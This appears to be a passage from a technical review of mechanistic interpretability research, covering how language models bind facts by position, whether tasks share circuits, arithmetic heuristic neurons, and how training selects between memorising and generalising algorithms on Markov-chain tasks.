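In October 2026, Zhou (2026), in *The Geometry of Contextual Relations*, reported that part of this process transfers between relations. The main experiments used lists of four facts, such as "Petra eats the buckwheat" and "Freya eats the amaranth". Zhou recorded the residual-stream vector h at the last token of the prompt and measured how it changed when the question switched from the first fact to the second:

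v(1→2) = average of [h(question about fact 2) − h(question about fact 1)]

The average covers many lists with different names and foods, and Zhou calls it an ordinal vector. If this vector represents a move from the first fact to the second, adding it to the question about Petra should make the model answer "amaranth", even though neither Freya nor amaranth appeared in the lists used to compute it.

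Across all moves between the four places, Qwen2.5-7B gave the intended answer in 84.1% of cases, Gemma-3-4B in 53.9% and Llama-3.1-8B in 36.2%. Random vectors of the same length almost never produced the intended answer. Vectors from lists worked less well when the new prompt was a short paragraph with varied verbs and unrelated sentences between the facts, with success rates of 44.5%, 42.4% and 14.0% respectively.

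Zhou showed that the vector encodes the position of a fact, not of a name, using lists in which one fact has two subjects. In "Alice and Bob eat the apple. Carol eats the pear", Carol is the third person but the subject of the second fact. Vectors chosen by the order of the facts gave the predicted answer in 65.3% of cases in Qwen, and vectors chosen by the order of the names never did. Zhou also added filler between the facts to separate their order from their distance in tokens, and all three models' answers matched the order much more often than the distance.

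The test across relations used six kinds of list: what people eat, own, do for work, which places they visited, which instrument they play and which sport they play. A vector from the same relation as the new list selected the intended fact in 72% of cases in Qwen, 47% in Gemma and 18% in Llama, compared with 70%, 46% and 16% for a vector from a different relation. A vector from sentences about food worked about as well on sentences about cities or jobs as on other sentences about food, whereas a linear decoder for a recalled relation usually transfers only to closely related relations.

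This is strong evidence that the relations share a representation of which fact the question is about. It is weaker evidence for a single algorithm, because Zhou did not test whether the same attention heads read the answer in each case. The six relations are also similar in form, since each sentence pairs one person with one thing and the question names the person. In a separate test with sentences such as "Alice loves Bob", the model's vectors depended on both the position of the fact and whether the question asked who loves or who is loved.

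Models learn to organise questions by the order of the facts in the prompt during training. Zhou found that after OLMo-2-7B had trained on 5 billion tokens, switching the question from one person to another changed the vector in nearly the same direction whichever person's fact came first. The model seemed to represent the person named in the question. By 42 billion tokens, reversing the order of the facts mostly reversed the direction of the change, although the model still answered only half the questions correctly.

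### How the two findings fit together

Zhou's averaging removes most of the information specific to a particular name or food, including what the lexical and reflexive mechanisms use. Adding the ordinal vector should change p in the formula but leave l and r pointing to the original fact. In the Petra example, the positional signal moves to amaranth while the other two still point to buckwheat. The high success rate in Qwen therefore suggests that position often outweighs the other two signals in a list of four, but it does not show that they are absent.

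The method could not have found a shared lexical procedure even if one existed. "Find the item that goes with this word" may be just as general as "find the second fact", but the request contains a specific word, so it doesn't work on a list that lacks that word. Tasks can therefore share a computation even when no single vector transfers between them.

The order signal also weakens as lists grow. When Zhou lengthened the lists from four facts to eight, the vector's success rate fell from 76% to 34% in Qwen, from 48% to 21% in Gemma and from 20% to 7% in Llama. The vectors for later places lay closer together, and facts whose vectors were close to others were harder to select. This could produce the blur that Gur-Arieh and colleagues found in the middle of longer lists. The two findings differ at the end of the list. Position was strong at both ends of the 20-group lists, but Zhou's vector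 worked best for the first fact and, in most lists, only slightly better for the last fact than for those just before it.

Zhou's summary that models represent the requested fact by its order, not by the name in the question, is therefore too broad for longer lists. Zhou acknowledges that models also use lexical and reflexive retrieval for these lists.

The same attention head can use both order and word identity. Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, studied heads in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-4B that attend to the right box in a list of nine objects and boxes. They found that two or three dimensions usually carried the order of the pairs and another nine or ten carried the identity of the object. Swapping either set of dimensions between the right box and a wrong one moved some of the head's attention to the wrong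 box, and swapping both sets moved most of it.

### Differences between models

The balance between the mechanisms varies with a model's design. Enouen and Galhotra (2026), in *Shifting Mechanisms*, repeated the patching test on 22 open-weight models with 20 items per list. They compared how often each model followed position with how often it followed either of the other two signals:

positional ratio = positional / (lexical + reflexive)

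Thirteen of the models apply rotary position encoding (RoPE) in the same way in every layer. RoPE gives attention heads information about how far apart tokens are. These models' ratios ran from 0.59 in Llama-3.1-8B to 1.85 in Qwen2.5-72B, and the positional mechanism was the most common of the three in all of them. The other nine models, which include Gemma 3, vary the encoding between layers. None of them had a ratio above 0.53, and the lexical or reflexive mechanism was the most common in each.

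These models differ in many other ways, so Enouen and Galhotra also compared small 665-million-parameter models that other researchers trained from scratch with the same settings. Removing RoPE from the layers that attend to the whole text, while keeping it in the layers that attend only to nearby tokens, cut the ratio from 0.30 to 0.14. A probe then identified an item's place in the list with 83% accuracy, down from 95%, but still identified the paired object 99% of the time.

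The small models with less position information were much better at finding several values for one key in a long text (80.8% against 35.0%). They were worse at picking the right key from four that shared two of their four words (57.4% against 84.6%). Training data may also matter. In *Seeing to Generalize* (2026), models trained only on text relied on position, while those also trained on images shifted to retrieval by content.

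Greater reliance on words does not seem enough to explain why Zhou's vector had so little effect in Llama-3.1-8B. Llama has the lowest positional ratio of the 13 RoPE models, but Gemma 3 follows position even less often in the same test, and the vector worked more than twice as well in Gemma-3-4B as in Llama in the test across relations. The comparison is imperfect because the two tests used lists of different lengths.

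Llama does represent order. In the test across relations, the order of the facts explained 41% to 52% of the variation in Llama's vectors between questions, compared with 26% to 35% in Gemma. Zhou also edited a relevant place, since inserting Llama's own vector for the other question at the same point gave the intended answer in at least 88% of cases. The ordinal vector isn't as weak in every Llama model. It succeeded 51.5% of the time in the smaller Llama-3.2-3B, against 36.2% in Llama-3.1-8B on the same kind of test.

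In another experiment, Zhou replaced the whole vector at the end of the prompt with one from a prompt whose list had different names and foods. Lexical and reflexive requests in that vector should match nothing in the current list, which leaves position as the main guide. Llama then chose the fact at the requested position in 51% of cases, compared with 26% for the ordinal vector on the same prompts. The rates were 81% compared with 56% for Qwen, and 72% compared with 44% for Gemma.

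The increase could mean that the lexical and reflexive signals had been counteracting the ordinal vector, or that the average loses details Llama needs to use the position. Zhou's experiments do not distinguish between these explanations, and neither accounts for Llama still failing in almost half the cases. The close match between 16% and 18% therefore shows that the vector's small effect in Llama carries over between relations, but not how much Llama normally depends on order to answer.

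## Whether one task is solved by one circuit

A model can combine several mechanisms to retrieve one paired item from a list, so even a simple task may not rely on a single mechanism. Two tasks that look quite different can also share many of the same components. *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, 2023) reported an early example of this sharing in GPT-2 Medium.

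### Shared heads in two tasks

One of their tasks was indirect object identification, in which the model must pick "Mary" as the person to whom John gave a drink. The other was about coloured objects. Its prompt gave one worked example, then listed, say, a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter, and asked for the pencil's colour. The researchers traced both tasks with path patching, a form of activation patching that lets a replaced output affect only chosen later components.

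In the name task, inhibition heads steer attention away from the repeated "John", and mover heads copy "Mary". In the colour task, early heads again detect a repeated word, this time "pencil". Three other heads, called content gatherers, bring information about the pencil to the last position, and mover heads copy the colour. The model therefore uses repetition to rule out a name in the first task and to find the relevant object in the second.

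Of the 32 heads in at least one of the two circuits, 25 (78%) were in both. Only the name task used the three inhibition heads and a negative mover head, which lowers the score of whatever it attends to, and only the colour task used the three content gatherers.

GPT-2 Medium always answered the colour question with one of the three listed colours, but chose the right one only 49.6% of the time. The three inhibition heads were active but attended to right and wrong colours alike. When Merullo and colleagues forced these heads and the negative mover head to split their attention between the two wrong colours, accuracy rose to 93.7%, and the model made no new mistakes.

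The model could not reach this accuracy unaided, because the researchers had to know which colours were wrong. Part of the gain is also nearly automatic, because the negative mover head lowers the score of any word it attends to. Redirecting that head alone raised accuracy to 78.1%. Redirecting only the inhibition heads raised it to 81.5%. This second result is more informative, because the inhibition heads act mostly through the mover heads. The mover heads then attended less to the wrong colours and contributed about three times as much to the right answer, as expected from the name task. This suggests that the link between the inhibition and mover heads works in both tasks.

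Merullo and colleagues picked the colour task because its strategy looked similar to the one for names, so the 78% overlap is not an estimate for tasks in general. They also examined a task in which the model completes an event's end year, which must be later than its start year. Only four of that task's 18 components were in the colour circuit and three in the name circuit. For recalling capital cities, the overlap was four of 16 components. All four were mover heads, so the tasks shared only the final copying step.

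Two tasks can overlap at the final step simply because they require the same kind of answer. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) acknowledges this problem in its own comparison. Heads selected on symbolic prompts also had an effect on ordinary-language prompts, but both kinds asked for a yes or no. The shared heads might combine the evidence in both cases or only help produce the "yes" or "no".

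The overlap between the name and colour tasks was also smaller in larger models. Of the ten heads with the largest direct effect on each task, five were the same in GPT-2 Large and none were in GPT-2 XL. However, four of the top heads for names in GPT-2 XL also acted as mover heads on the colour task, without being among the ten most important there. This preliminary analysis covered only the last step. It suggests that a larger model may do the same computation with different heads, so a low overlap is weak evidence for separate algorithms.

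### One circuit from two kinds of prompt

Most searches for a circuit start with a set of prompts for one task. For each connection e between two components, the researcher estimates how much it contributes to the answer on each prompt, and then takes the average:

score(e) = [s(e, x₁) + s(e, x₂) + … + s(e, xₙ)] / n

Here s(e, x₁) is the contribution of connection e on the first prompt. The circuit consists of the connections with the highest average contributions. This procedure returns one circuit whether or not the model handles all the prompts the same way.

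Rai and colleagues tested the procedure on prompts that need different mechanisms. They mixed sums such as "10 + 50 =" with binding questions about which object is in which box, and kept the top 5% of connections in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The table gives the faithfulness of each circuit, where 1 means it matches the full model and 0 means it does no better than the baseline.

| Prompts used to find the circuit | Faithfulness on arithmetic | Faithfulness on binding |
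|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic only | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Binding only | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Half of each | 0.92 | 0.70 |

The first two circuits are almost useless on each other's task, but the circuit from mixed prompts works on both. It scores 0.70 on binding, against 0.60 for the binding circuit, a difference about the size of the sampling noise for that task. Someone who saw only the third row could easily conclude that the model uses one mechanism to add numbers and to find objects in boxes.

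The connections in the mixed circuit, however, suggest that the search mostly merged two existing circuits rather than finding a new one that serves both tasks. Of these connections, 28% were in both of the separate circuits, 15% only in the arithmetic circuit, 55% only in the binding circuit, and 2% in neither. Llama has roughly a million connections, so even 5% of them could contain more than one mechanism.

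The same thing happened in all ten combinations of model and task pair that Rai and colleagues tested with their main method. In GPT-2 small, the circuit for continuing repeated sequences scored −0.47 on the name task, which is worse than the baseline, while a circuit from equal numbers of both kinds of prompt scored 0.63 on each. With a cruder estimate of the contributions, however, the mixed circuit for arithmetic and binding in Llama scored 0.71 on arithmetic and only 0.08 on binding, so the search had in effect found a circuit for arithmetic alone. A circuit can therefore be faithful even if it mixes several mechanisms, but mixed prompts don't always produce such a circuit.

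### Circuits for variants of one task

Rai and colleagues then looked for the same problem within single tasks. They wrote 32 variants of four tasks, changing the difficulty, the sentence structure or the kind of item. For example, one variant of the name task had three people instead of two, and another replaced the names with "Person X" and "Person Y". They found a circuit for each variant and tested it on other variants of the same task that differed in only one of these ways.

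A circuit Cᵢ, found on variant i, fails to transfer to variant j if it does clearly worse there than variant j's own circuit:

f(Cⱼ, Dⱼ) − f(Cᵢ, Dⱼ) > noise

f is faithfulness and Dⱼ is the set of test prompts for variant j. To estimate the noise, the researchers repeatedly resampled the 200 test prompts of each variant and measured how far the score of its own circuit moved by chance. They used the larger of the two variants' values, and the median value across variants was 0.056. The table shows the results for 136 pairs of variants, counted separately for each of three models.

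| Task | Both circuits transfer | Only one transfers | Neither transfers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object identification | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Binding | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Arithmetic | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Sequence completion | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 43 | 86 | 7 |

Both circuits transferred in fewer than a third of the pairs. But 101 of the 136 pairs come from the binding task, so the totals mostly reflect that task.

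The most common outcome is transfer in only one direction, which is hard to interpret. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the circuit for questions about the first item in a list of eight scored 0.27 on questions about the eighth, while the eighth item's own circuit scored 0.93. The eighth item's circuit scored 1.22 on questions about the first, higher than the first item's own circuit, which scored 0.80.

Rai and colleagues consider two explanations possible. Finding the eighth item may take everything that finding the first one takes, plus some further steps, in which case one mechanism contains the other. Or the model may use two different mechanisms that share some parts, and the circuit for the eighth item may happen to include enough of the other mechanism to find the first item too.

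One case in the name task fits the first reading well. In Llama, the circuit for two names scored only 0.57 on prompts with three names, compared with 0.98 for the native circuit. The circuit for three names scored 0.98 on prompts with two names, compared with 0.90 for the native circuit. A third name gives the model one more candidate to rule out, so the three-name task could plausibly need the two-name components plus some extra ones. The scores alone cannot confirm this, because a circuit built from two partly separate mechanisms could also produce them.

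The test can also make transfer look one-way when it isn't. It compares a circuit from another variant with the target variant's own circuit, so transfer is easier to a variant whose own circuit is poor. When the noise is very small, the test also counts a trivial difference as a failure. On arithmetic, no transferred circuit fell more than about 0.03 short of the target variant's own circuit, yet two of the five pairs count as one-way.

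The overlap between circuits also doesn't show whether a task is solved by one circuit. Rai and colleagues divided the number of connections that two circuits share by the number that appear in either. The median was 0.54 for pairs that transferred both ways, 0.55 for one-way pairs and 0.45 for pairs that failed both ways. Circuits from two halves of the same variant's prompts had an overlap of only 0.58, so the search for circuits may itself cause much of the difference between any two of them.

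The seven pairs that failed in both directions are better evidence for separate mechanisms. In all three models, the circuits for names and for letters ("Person X") failed on each other's prompts. In GPT-2 small, the name circuit scored 0.56 on letters, where the letter circuit scored 0.83, and the letter circuit scored 0.60 on names, where the name circuit scored 0.73. However, the prompts differ in more than their labels, because the letter prompts end in "gave a drink to Person", so the model has to continue after a word that has already occurred several times.

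The other failure in the name task was in Llama, between prompts with three names and prompts with an added filler sentence. The three failures in binding all involved the last of eight items. This fits the earlier finding that the mixture of binding mechanisms changes along a list, though Rai and colleagues did not check which mechanisms their circuits contain. One of the binding failures was marginal, since Qwen's circuit for the eighth item still scored 0.92 on the fourth item, compared with 0.98 for the fourth item's own circuit.

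Sequence completion gives the best support for a single mechanism. The prompts repeated lists of names, and the variants differed in how much of the preceding text the model had to match to find the next name. In all nine pairs of variants, each variant's circuit also worked on the other's prompts, as one would expect if the model uses one general copying procedure like the one induction heads perform. In Llama, this held even for some circuits that overlapped by as little as 0.40. But the researchers varied only the difficulty of this task, not the wording or the kind of item, so this was an easier test than the one for the name task.

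### The same heads with different signals

A circuit averaged over many prompts can also miss differences in what the heads communicate. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Tassis and colleagues, 2026) uses a method that extracts a circuit from a single run on one prompt. The method identifies the components that determine where each attention head attends, along with the signals that pass between them. A signal here is a small part of the residual stream that one component writes and another reads.

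The circuits for individual indirect object identification prompts fell into distinct clusters. Attention heads received systematically different signals in different clusters, which Franco and colleagues interpret as different mechanisms for identifying the right name. Across four languages, the model used many of the same components, but the signals were often specific to one language. Related languages had more similar circuits.

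The signals suggest that the heads do the same job in every language but recognise the relevant word by different features. Comparing only the lists of heads would miss this difference. This would also fit an earlier result by Nainani and colleagues (2024). According to *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers*, they found that GPT-2 reused the published circuit for names when the prompts changed, but with additional connections feeding into it.

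### Grouping prompts before the search

Rai and colleagues propose sorting the prompts before looking for circuits. The idea is that prompts which depend on similar connections probably use similar mechanisms. Their method works as follows:

1. Estimate the contribution of every connection on each prompt separately.
2. For each prompt, keep the smallest set of connections that accounts for 99% of the total contribution. Mark these connections 1 and the rest 0.
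3. Compress this long list of ones and zeros to 20 numbers that preserve the main differences between prompts.
4. Group the prompts with k-means, a standard algorithm that puts nearby points in the same cluster.
5. Run an ordinary circuit search on each cluster.
6. Test each resulting circuit on new prompts of every kind, to see which ones it explains.

When the prompts came from several tasks, every cluster contained prompts from only one task in all three models, even though the method had no access to the task labels. In GPT-2 small, it produced three clusters of repeated sequences and four of name prompts, and the circuits from one task barely worked on the other.

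The results within tasks were less clear. For the seven pairs of variants where neither circuit transferred, the method separated the variants almost entirely, with all the name prompts and 87% to 99% of the binding prompts falling into clusters dominated by one variant. But the resulting circuits clearly explained different variants in only four of the seven pairs, and weakly in a fifth. Random splits of the prompts also produced a visible difference between circuits in two of the seven. For pairs that transferred in one or both directions, clustering was not consistently better than random splitting.

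In these tests, the researchers also had to set the number of clusters to match the variants they had written, because the automatic rule they had used across tasks typically returned ten clusters for data with two or three variants. They did not give the method each prompt's variant, but they did give it the number of groups, which someone with an unfamiliar set of prompts would not know.

A cluster may also reflect a difference that has little to do with the mechanism. In Llama, sums with two numbers and sums with three fell into separate clusters, although each variant's circuit worked almost equally well on both. One group of repeated-sequence prompts formed a nearly pure cluster, even though circuits for that task transferred in both directions. Rai and colleagues therefore treat clusters as hypotheses to test. Errors in the first step's estimates could also lead the method to group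 prompts wrongly.

### Arithmetic from many small rules

Successful transfer between variants does not show that a model uses one simple procedure. In arithmetic, for example, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, found a circuit for short sums in Llama3-8B with an average faithfulness of 0.96. A few attention heads bring the numbers and the operator to the last position, and the feedforward layers in the second half of the network then produce the answer. Many neurons in those layers follow narrow rules that the researchers call heuristics.

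For the prompt "226 − 68 =", one neuron is active because the result lies between 150 and 180, and it raises the scores of numbers in that range. It does not single out 158. As a simplified illustration, suppose that three neurons each add 1 point to the answers they favour:

| Candidate answer | Between 150 and 180 | Between 140 and 160 | Ends in 8 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 148 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
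| 155 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| 158 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 168 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |

The right answer gets the highest score, although no single neuron has calculated it. In the real model, the increases vary in size and many more neurons take part. Some neurons respond to only one of the two numbers, for instance when the first number is even, and these often pass information to later layers instead of raising the scores of particular answers.

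About 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5% of the total, were enough for the circuit to work well. Nikankin and colleagues sorted 91% of these neurons into types of rule. When they switched off all the neurons for one rule, accuracy on the sums to which the rule applied fell by an average of 29% from an initial 95%, and accuracy on other sums fell less. The model still got most answers right because several rules support each answer. Accuracy dropped much further when the researchers switched off neurons from many of the rules that applied to a particular sum than when they switched off the same number of neurons for unrelated rules.

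They found similar results in Llama3-70B, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J. In Pythia, removing 25 of the relevant neurons per layer brought accuracy close to zero at every training checkpoint they tested, so they saw no sign that the rules had replaced an earlier mechanism.

Whether this counts as one algorithm depends on the level of description. The model could be said to follow a single procedure, adding up the contributions of every rule that applies. But it has nothing like the column method taught in school, where the same few steps work for numbers of any size. The rules also differ between operations. Roughly 45% of the important neurons for each of addition, subtraction, multiplication and division were unique to that operation.

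Rai and colleagues could not have detected this variety, because they treated each feedforward layer as a single component. Their arithmetic variants were also all additions, differing in wording and number of terms. If every variant uses mostly the same set of rules, circuits will transfer well between variants even though different sums depend on different rules.

Nikankin and colleagues found no support for the idea that the model fails on sums that few of its rules cover. On average, slightly more rules applied to the sums it got wrong than to the sums it got right. The rules gave less total support to the correct answer on the sums it got wrong, but the difference was small, so it only partly explains the model's errors.

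The researchers also sorted neurons by types of rule they had recognised by eye, so they may have missed patterns that are less obvious to people. All four models store numbers up to some limit as single tokens. A model that reads one digit at a time could work through the digits in order, and Nikankin and colleagues accept that it might have learned a different method.

### Different mechanisms for successive predictions

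A model may even change mechanism from one token of an answer to the next. Daniels, Davis and colleagues (2025), in *Decomposing Prediction Mechanisms for In-Context Recall*, trained a transformer with 2.42 million parameters on sequences of vectors. Each sequence followed a hidden rule

xᵢ₊₁ = U xᵢ

where x is a list of five numbers and U is a matrix that stays the same throughout the sequence. The training examples interleaved pieces of several sequences, with a label before each piece to identify the sequence it came from. The labels changed from one example to the next, so the model had to learn their meaning from the context.

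Suppose a sequence breaks off at x₁₀ and its label later reappears. To predict x₁₁, the model has to use the label, because nothing else shows which sequence is about to resume. Once x₁₁ has appeared, the model could predict x₁₂ either by still relying on the label or by working out which of the earlier sequences would produce x₁₁ and continuing that one. The second method works because the sequences contain no noise.

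Daniels and colleagues found that the model used the sequence's label for the first prediction and largely ignored it for the second. This differs from the simplest design, which would look up the sequence once by its label and then continue it. They also removed as many connections as they could while preserving each prediction, and report that the two remaining circuits were completely distinct. The model learned to make the second prediction much earlier in training, although both predictions require it to recall the same hidden rule.

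Averaging over all positions in these sequences could have merged the two mechanisms into one circuit, as happened with arithmetic and binding. Many experiments on language models avoid this problem by testing only single-token answers, but their results may not apply to the rest of a longer answer.

Daniels and colleagues looked for the same pattern in the language model OLMo by testing its training checkpoints on a translation task with examples in the prompt. The model learned to continue a translation correctly before it learned to start one. This order matches the one in the small transformer and is consistent with two mechanisms. The result is weaker evidence than the finding of separate circuits, because the first word of a translation reveals part of the answer, which could make the second word easier to predict with any mechanism.

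## How training selects one algorithm over another

Researchers can more easily explain why training produces a particular algorithm if they use a task where they can write down the plausible algorithms in advance and check which one matches the model's output. *Competition Dynamics Shape Algorithmic Phases of In-Context Learning* (Park, Lubana and colleagues, 2024) proposes such a task, in which the model predicts the next state of a Markov chain.

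A Markov chain is a random sequence in which the probability of each next state depends only on the current state. Park and colleagues used chains whose states were ten symbols. Each chain had its own transition matrix, a table of the probabilities of moving from any symbol to any other. They drew between 4 and 2,048 random matrices and trained two-layer transformers on sequences generated from them, without labeling which chain each sequence came from. They then tested each model on new sequences from the training chains and on sequences from chains outside the training set.

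### Four ways to predict the next state

A memorising predictor stores the tables of the training chains, infers which chains probably produced the sequence, and predicts from their tables. A generalising predictor estimates the next state from the sequence alone. Either predictor can use single-state counts (how often each state occurs) or pair counts (how often each state follows each other state), which gives four combinations.

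Suppose there are only two states, and the sequence so far is A B A B A A B A. Five of the eight states are A, so a generalising predictor that uses single-state counts gives A a probability of 5/8 of coming next. With pair counts, it uses only the states that followed earlier occurrences of A, the current state. Three of those four states were B, so it gives B a probability of 3/4.

Now suppose that training included two equally common chains, one that switches state with probability 0.9 and one that switches with probability 0.5. The sequence contains six switches and one repeat. Apart from the first state, which is equally likely under both chains, the probability of the sequence is

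first chain: 0.9⁶ × 0.1 ≈ 0.053

second chain: 0.5⁷ ≈ 0.008

A memorising predictor that uses pair counts therefore gives the first chain a weight of 0.053 / (0.053 + 0.008) ≈ 0.87, and gives B a probability of 0.87 × 0.9 + 0.13 × 0.5 ≈ 0.85. A and B are equally common in both chains over the long run, so single-state counts can't separate the chains. A memorising predictor that uses single-state counts weights the two chains equally and gives B a probability of 0.70.

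| Probability that B comes next | Single-state counts | Pair counts |
|---|---|---|
| Generalising | 0.375 | 0.75 |
| Memorising | 0.70 | 0.85 |

These are raw frequencies for the generalising predictors. Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, add 1 to every count so that a short sequence does not rule out states it happens to lack:

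single-state counts: P(next is t) = (n_t + 1) / (n + C)

pair counts: P(next is t, given current state c) = (m_ct + 1) / (n_c + C)

Here n is the length of the sequence, n_t is the number of times t occurs, m_ct is the number of times t follows c, n_c is the total number of successors of c, and C is the number of possible states. In the example, this lowers the pair-count estimate for B from 3/4 to 4/6.

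Memorising needs less text than generalising. With 128 training chains, the ideal memorising predictor with pair counts came close to its best performance after about 100 states, while the generalising one needed about 10,000 states to do almost as well. This advantage disappears on an unfamiliar chain. If a new chain switches state with probability 0.7, a long sequence from it fits the training chain with probability 0.5 better than the one with 0.9. The memorising predictor then assigns nearly all its probability to the 0.5 chain and predicts a switch with probability 0.5, whereas an estimate from the sequence's pair counts approaches 0.7.

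### Changes of algorithm during training

Gibson and colleagues trained two-layer transformers with one attention head per layer on sequences of up to 256 states. They saved copies of the networks throughout training and compared their output with that of all four predictors. The output nearly always resembled that of one predictor, depending on the training time and the number of chains in the training set. Park and colleagues had found the same pattern and used the term "algorithmic phases" for the regions where one predictor describes the output.

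| Training chains | Order of algorithms during training |
|---|---|
| Fewer than about 94 | Generalising from single-state counts, then memorising from single-state counts, then gradually memorising from pair counts |
| About 94 to 7,000 | Generalising from single-state counts, then abruptly from pair counts, and later memorising from pair counts |
| More than about 7,000 | Generalising from single-state counts, then abruptly from pair counts, with no later change |

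The thresholds are specific to this task and network size. Park and colleagues used longer sequences and a different measure, and saw a sharp change at around 64 chains. They also found that model size shifts the boundaries. The overall pattern is more consistent, since Gibson and colleagues found all four phases in every variation of the architecture and data they tried except a one-layer network, which never used pair counts.

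The middle row describes temporary generalisation. In one of Park and colleagues' runs, with 128 chains, errors on both familiar and unfamiliar chains dropped after about 600 training steps, when an induction head formed. Errors on the unfamiliar chains later rose. Training only rewards good predictions on the training chains, and memorising those chains eventually gives better predictions than counting pairs. Gibson and colleagues describe the change as a form of overfitting. Someone who examined the network only at the end of training would find a memorising algorithm and no sign that it had once handled new chains well.

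### Different circuits for counting and memorising

To find the circuits, Gibson and colleagues ablated one connection at a time. They kept the connections that mattered most, made small corrections, and checked that the network still performed well with only those left.

The circuit that generalises from pair counts is an induction circuit. Its first attention layer copies the previous state to each position. Its second layer then averages the states that followed every earlier occurrence of the current state, instead of copying just one of them. In A B A B A A B A, the current state is A and the earlier As were followed by B, B, A and B, so the circuit would predict B with probability 3/4.

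The memorising circuit starts the same way but then encodes, pools and decodes:

1. The first attention layer brings the previous state to each position, and the first feedforward layer encodes the pair of states there as a vector.
2. The second attention layer averages these vectors over the whole sequence. The average serves as a task vector that identifies the chain.
3. The second feedforward layer combines the task vector with the current state to produce the prediction.

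If λ is the encoding and ψ the decoding, this amounts to

task vector φ = average of λ(previous state, state) over the sequence

prediction = ψ(current state, φ)

The encoding of each pair of consecutive states has to be nonlinear. If it were the sum of one vector for the previous state and one for the current state, averaging would only preserve how often each state occurs. The sequences A B A B A B A B and A A A A B B B B would have almost the same average, although their pairs are very different. Once the attention weights are computed, attention can only mix vectors linearly, so the network needs the feedforward layer to encode the pairs.

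Activation patching supports this description. When the researchers moved the task vector from a sequence from one chain into a run on a sequence from another, the network used the first chain's table to make predictions for the current state in the second sequence. Linear decoders also recovered the chain's identity from the task vector better than the pair counts. The vector therefore seems to work more like a label for a stored table than a summary of the statistics.

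This is a small, fully traceable version of the task vectors that Hendel and colleagues moved between prompts in large models. The switch from induction to task vectors also resembles the change from induction heads to function-vector heads in Pythia, but in the Markov task the switch made the network worse on unfamiliar chains.

A task vector can also support generalisation. Gibson and colleagues built a simplified network that could only encode, pool and decode, so it could not form an induction head. When it was trained on enough chains and its task vector had at least about 100 dimensions (one for each possible pair of the ten states), it came close to the ideal generalising predictor. With few chains, it memorised even when the vector had room for all the pair statistics. Since the same kind of circuit can carry out either algorithm, finding a task vector in a language model does not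 show whether the model is recalling a familiar task or estimating a new one.

### Why the induction circuit forms suddenly

Two parts of the induction circuit have to develop together because each is of little use without the other. The first layer attends to the previous state, and the second layer looks for a match using the previous states that the first layer supplies. It is therefore not obvious how training starts to develop either part.

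Gibson and colleagues studied this in a reduced transformer with eight parameters plus weights for relative position. Two quantities turned out to control the change: δ, the strength of attention to the previous state, and β, the strength of matching in the second layer. Close to the starting point, both grow at a small, steady rate:

rate of growth of β ≈ I(1 + 1/2 + … + 1/N) / 3N

rate of growth of δ ≈ F / 3N

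N is the length of the sequence, and I and F are positive constants set by the statistics of the chains. F comes from a weak tendency of random chains to return to their state from two steps earlier, which slightly rewards attention to the previous state. I comes from an equally weak correlation that rewards matching. For a long period, the two growing quantities increase slowly and barely affect the loss. Once both are large enough, attention becomes selective and the loss drops sharply.

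The researchers tested this by randomizing the second-to-last state of each training sequence, which removes the short-range tendency behind F. As predicted, δ then grew with the square of training time instead of in proportion to it. The theory also predicts that the time before the change grows roughly as N / log N when the network trains only on the final prediction, much more slowly than in Muşat and colleagues' minimal task. The predicted scaling did not hold for transformers with rotary position encoding, which many current language models use, and more sophisticated training procedures introduced effects that the theory omits.

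These results show that weak regularities in the data can determine whether and when a network learns a general algorithm, even though the finished circuit does not use those regularities. They do little to explain why the network sometimes memorises first.

### Speed of learning

According to Gibson and colleagues, the lower threshold depends on whether the memorising circuit or the induction circuit becomes useful first. The induction circuit takes about the same time regardless of the number of training chains, while memorising takes longer when there are more of them. The induction circuit therefore becomes useful first only when there are many chains.

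To see why an early lead might matter, suppose that the network's prediction is a mixture of the predictions of two circuits, a and b:

prediction = g · p_a + (1 − g) · p_b

If circuit a gives the correct next state a probability of 0.3 and circuit b gives it 0.2, training raises g, circuit a's share of the mixture. Each circuit's learning signal is proportional to its share, so once g reaches 0.9, circuit b gets only a tenth of the signal it would get on its own (leaving aside other effects on the loss). A circuit that would eventually have been better can therefore stay undeveloped because another one was useful earlier.

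The researchers tested this explanation by separately changing how fast each circuit formed. To slow the induction circuit, they cut the learning signal for attention to the previous state to a tenth, without changing what the network could compute. They also extended training to give the circuit time to form. The lower threshold roughly doubled. In a different experiment, they sped up memorising by giving the network the identity of the chain, and the threshold rose about tenfold.

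Slowing the circuit is the more convincing of the two tests. It changes only the learning signal, so neither the network's capacity nor the training chains can explain why the threshold moved. The other test, supplying the chain's identity, changes the problem because the network no longer has to infer that identity from the sequence.

At the threshold itself, Gibson and colleagues trained 64 networks on the same 94 chains, each with different random starting weights. Some formed an induction circuit early, while others had not formed one after 50,000 steps. Random differences in starting weights were therefore enough to determine which algorithm a network learned.

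### Limited capacity

The upper threshold has a different explanation. Between the two thresholds, networks generalise for a while and then begin to memorise, and the wait gets longer as the number of chains grows. Gibson and colleagues found that the length of the wait fits

waiting time ∝ 1 / (7,000 − number of chains)²

apart from a small correction. By this formula, the wait becomes infinite at about 7,000 chains, and beyond that the network never memorises.

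This threshold is an extrapolation, because no experiment can rule out that a network would change with more training. A second estimate gives it some support. With more than about 256 chains, networks memorised only some of them, and the proportion fell steadily as the number of chains rose. If that trend continued, a network would memorise none at about 5,000 chains. The two estimates agree on the order of magnitude, but they do not establish a sharp limit, because both extrapolate from similar networks.

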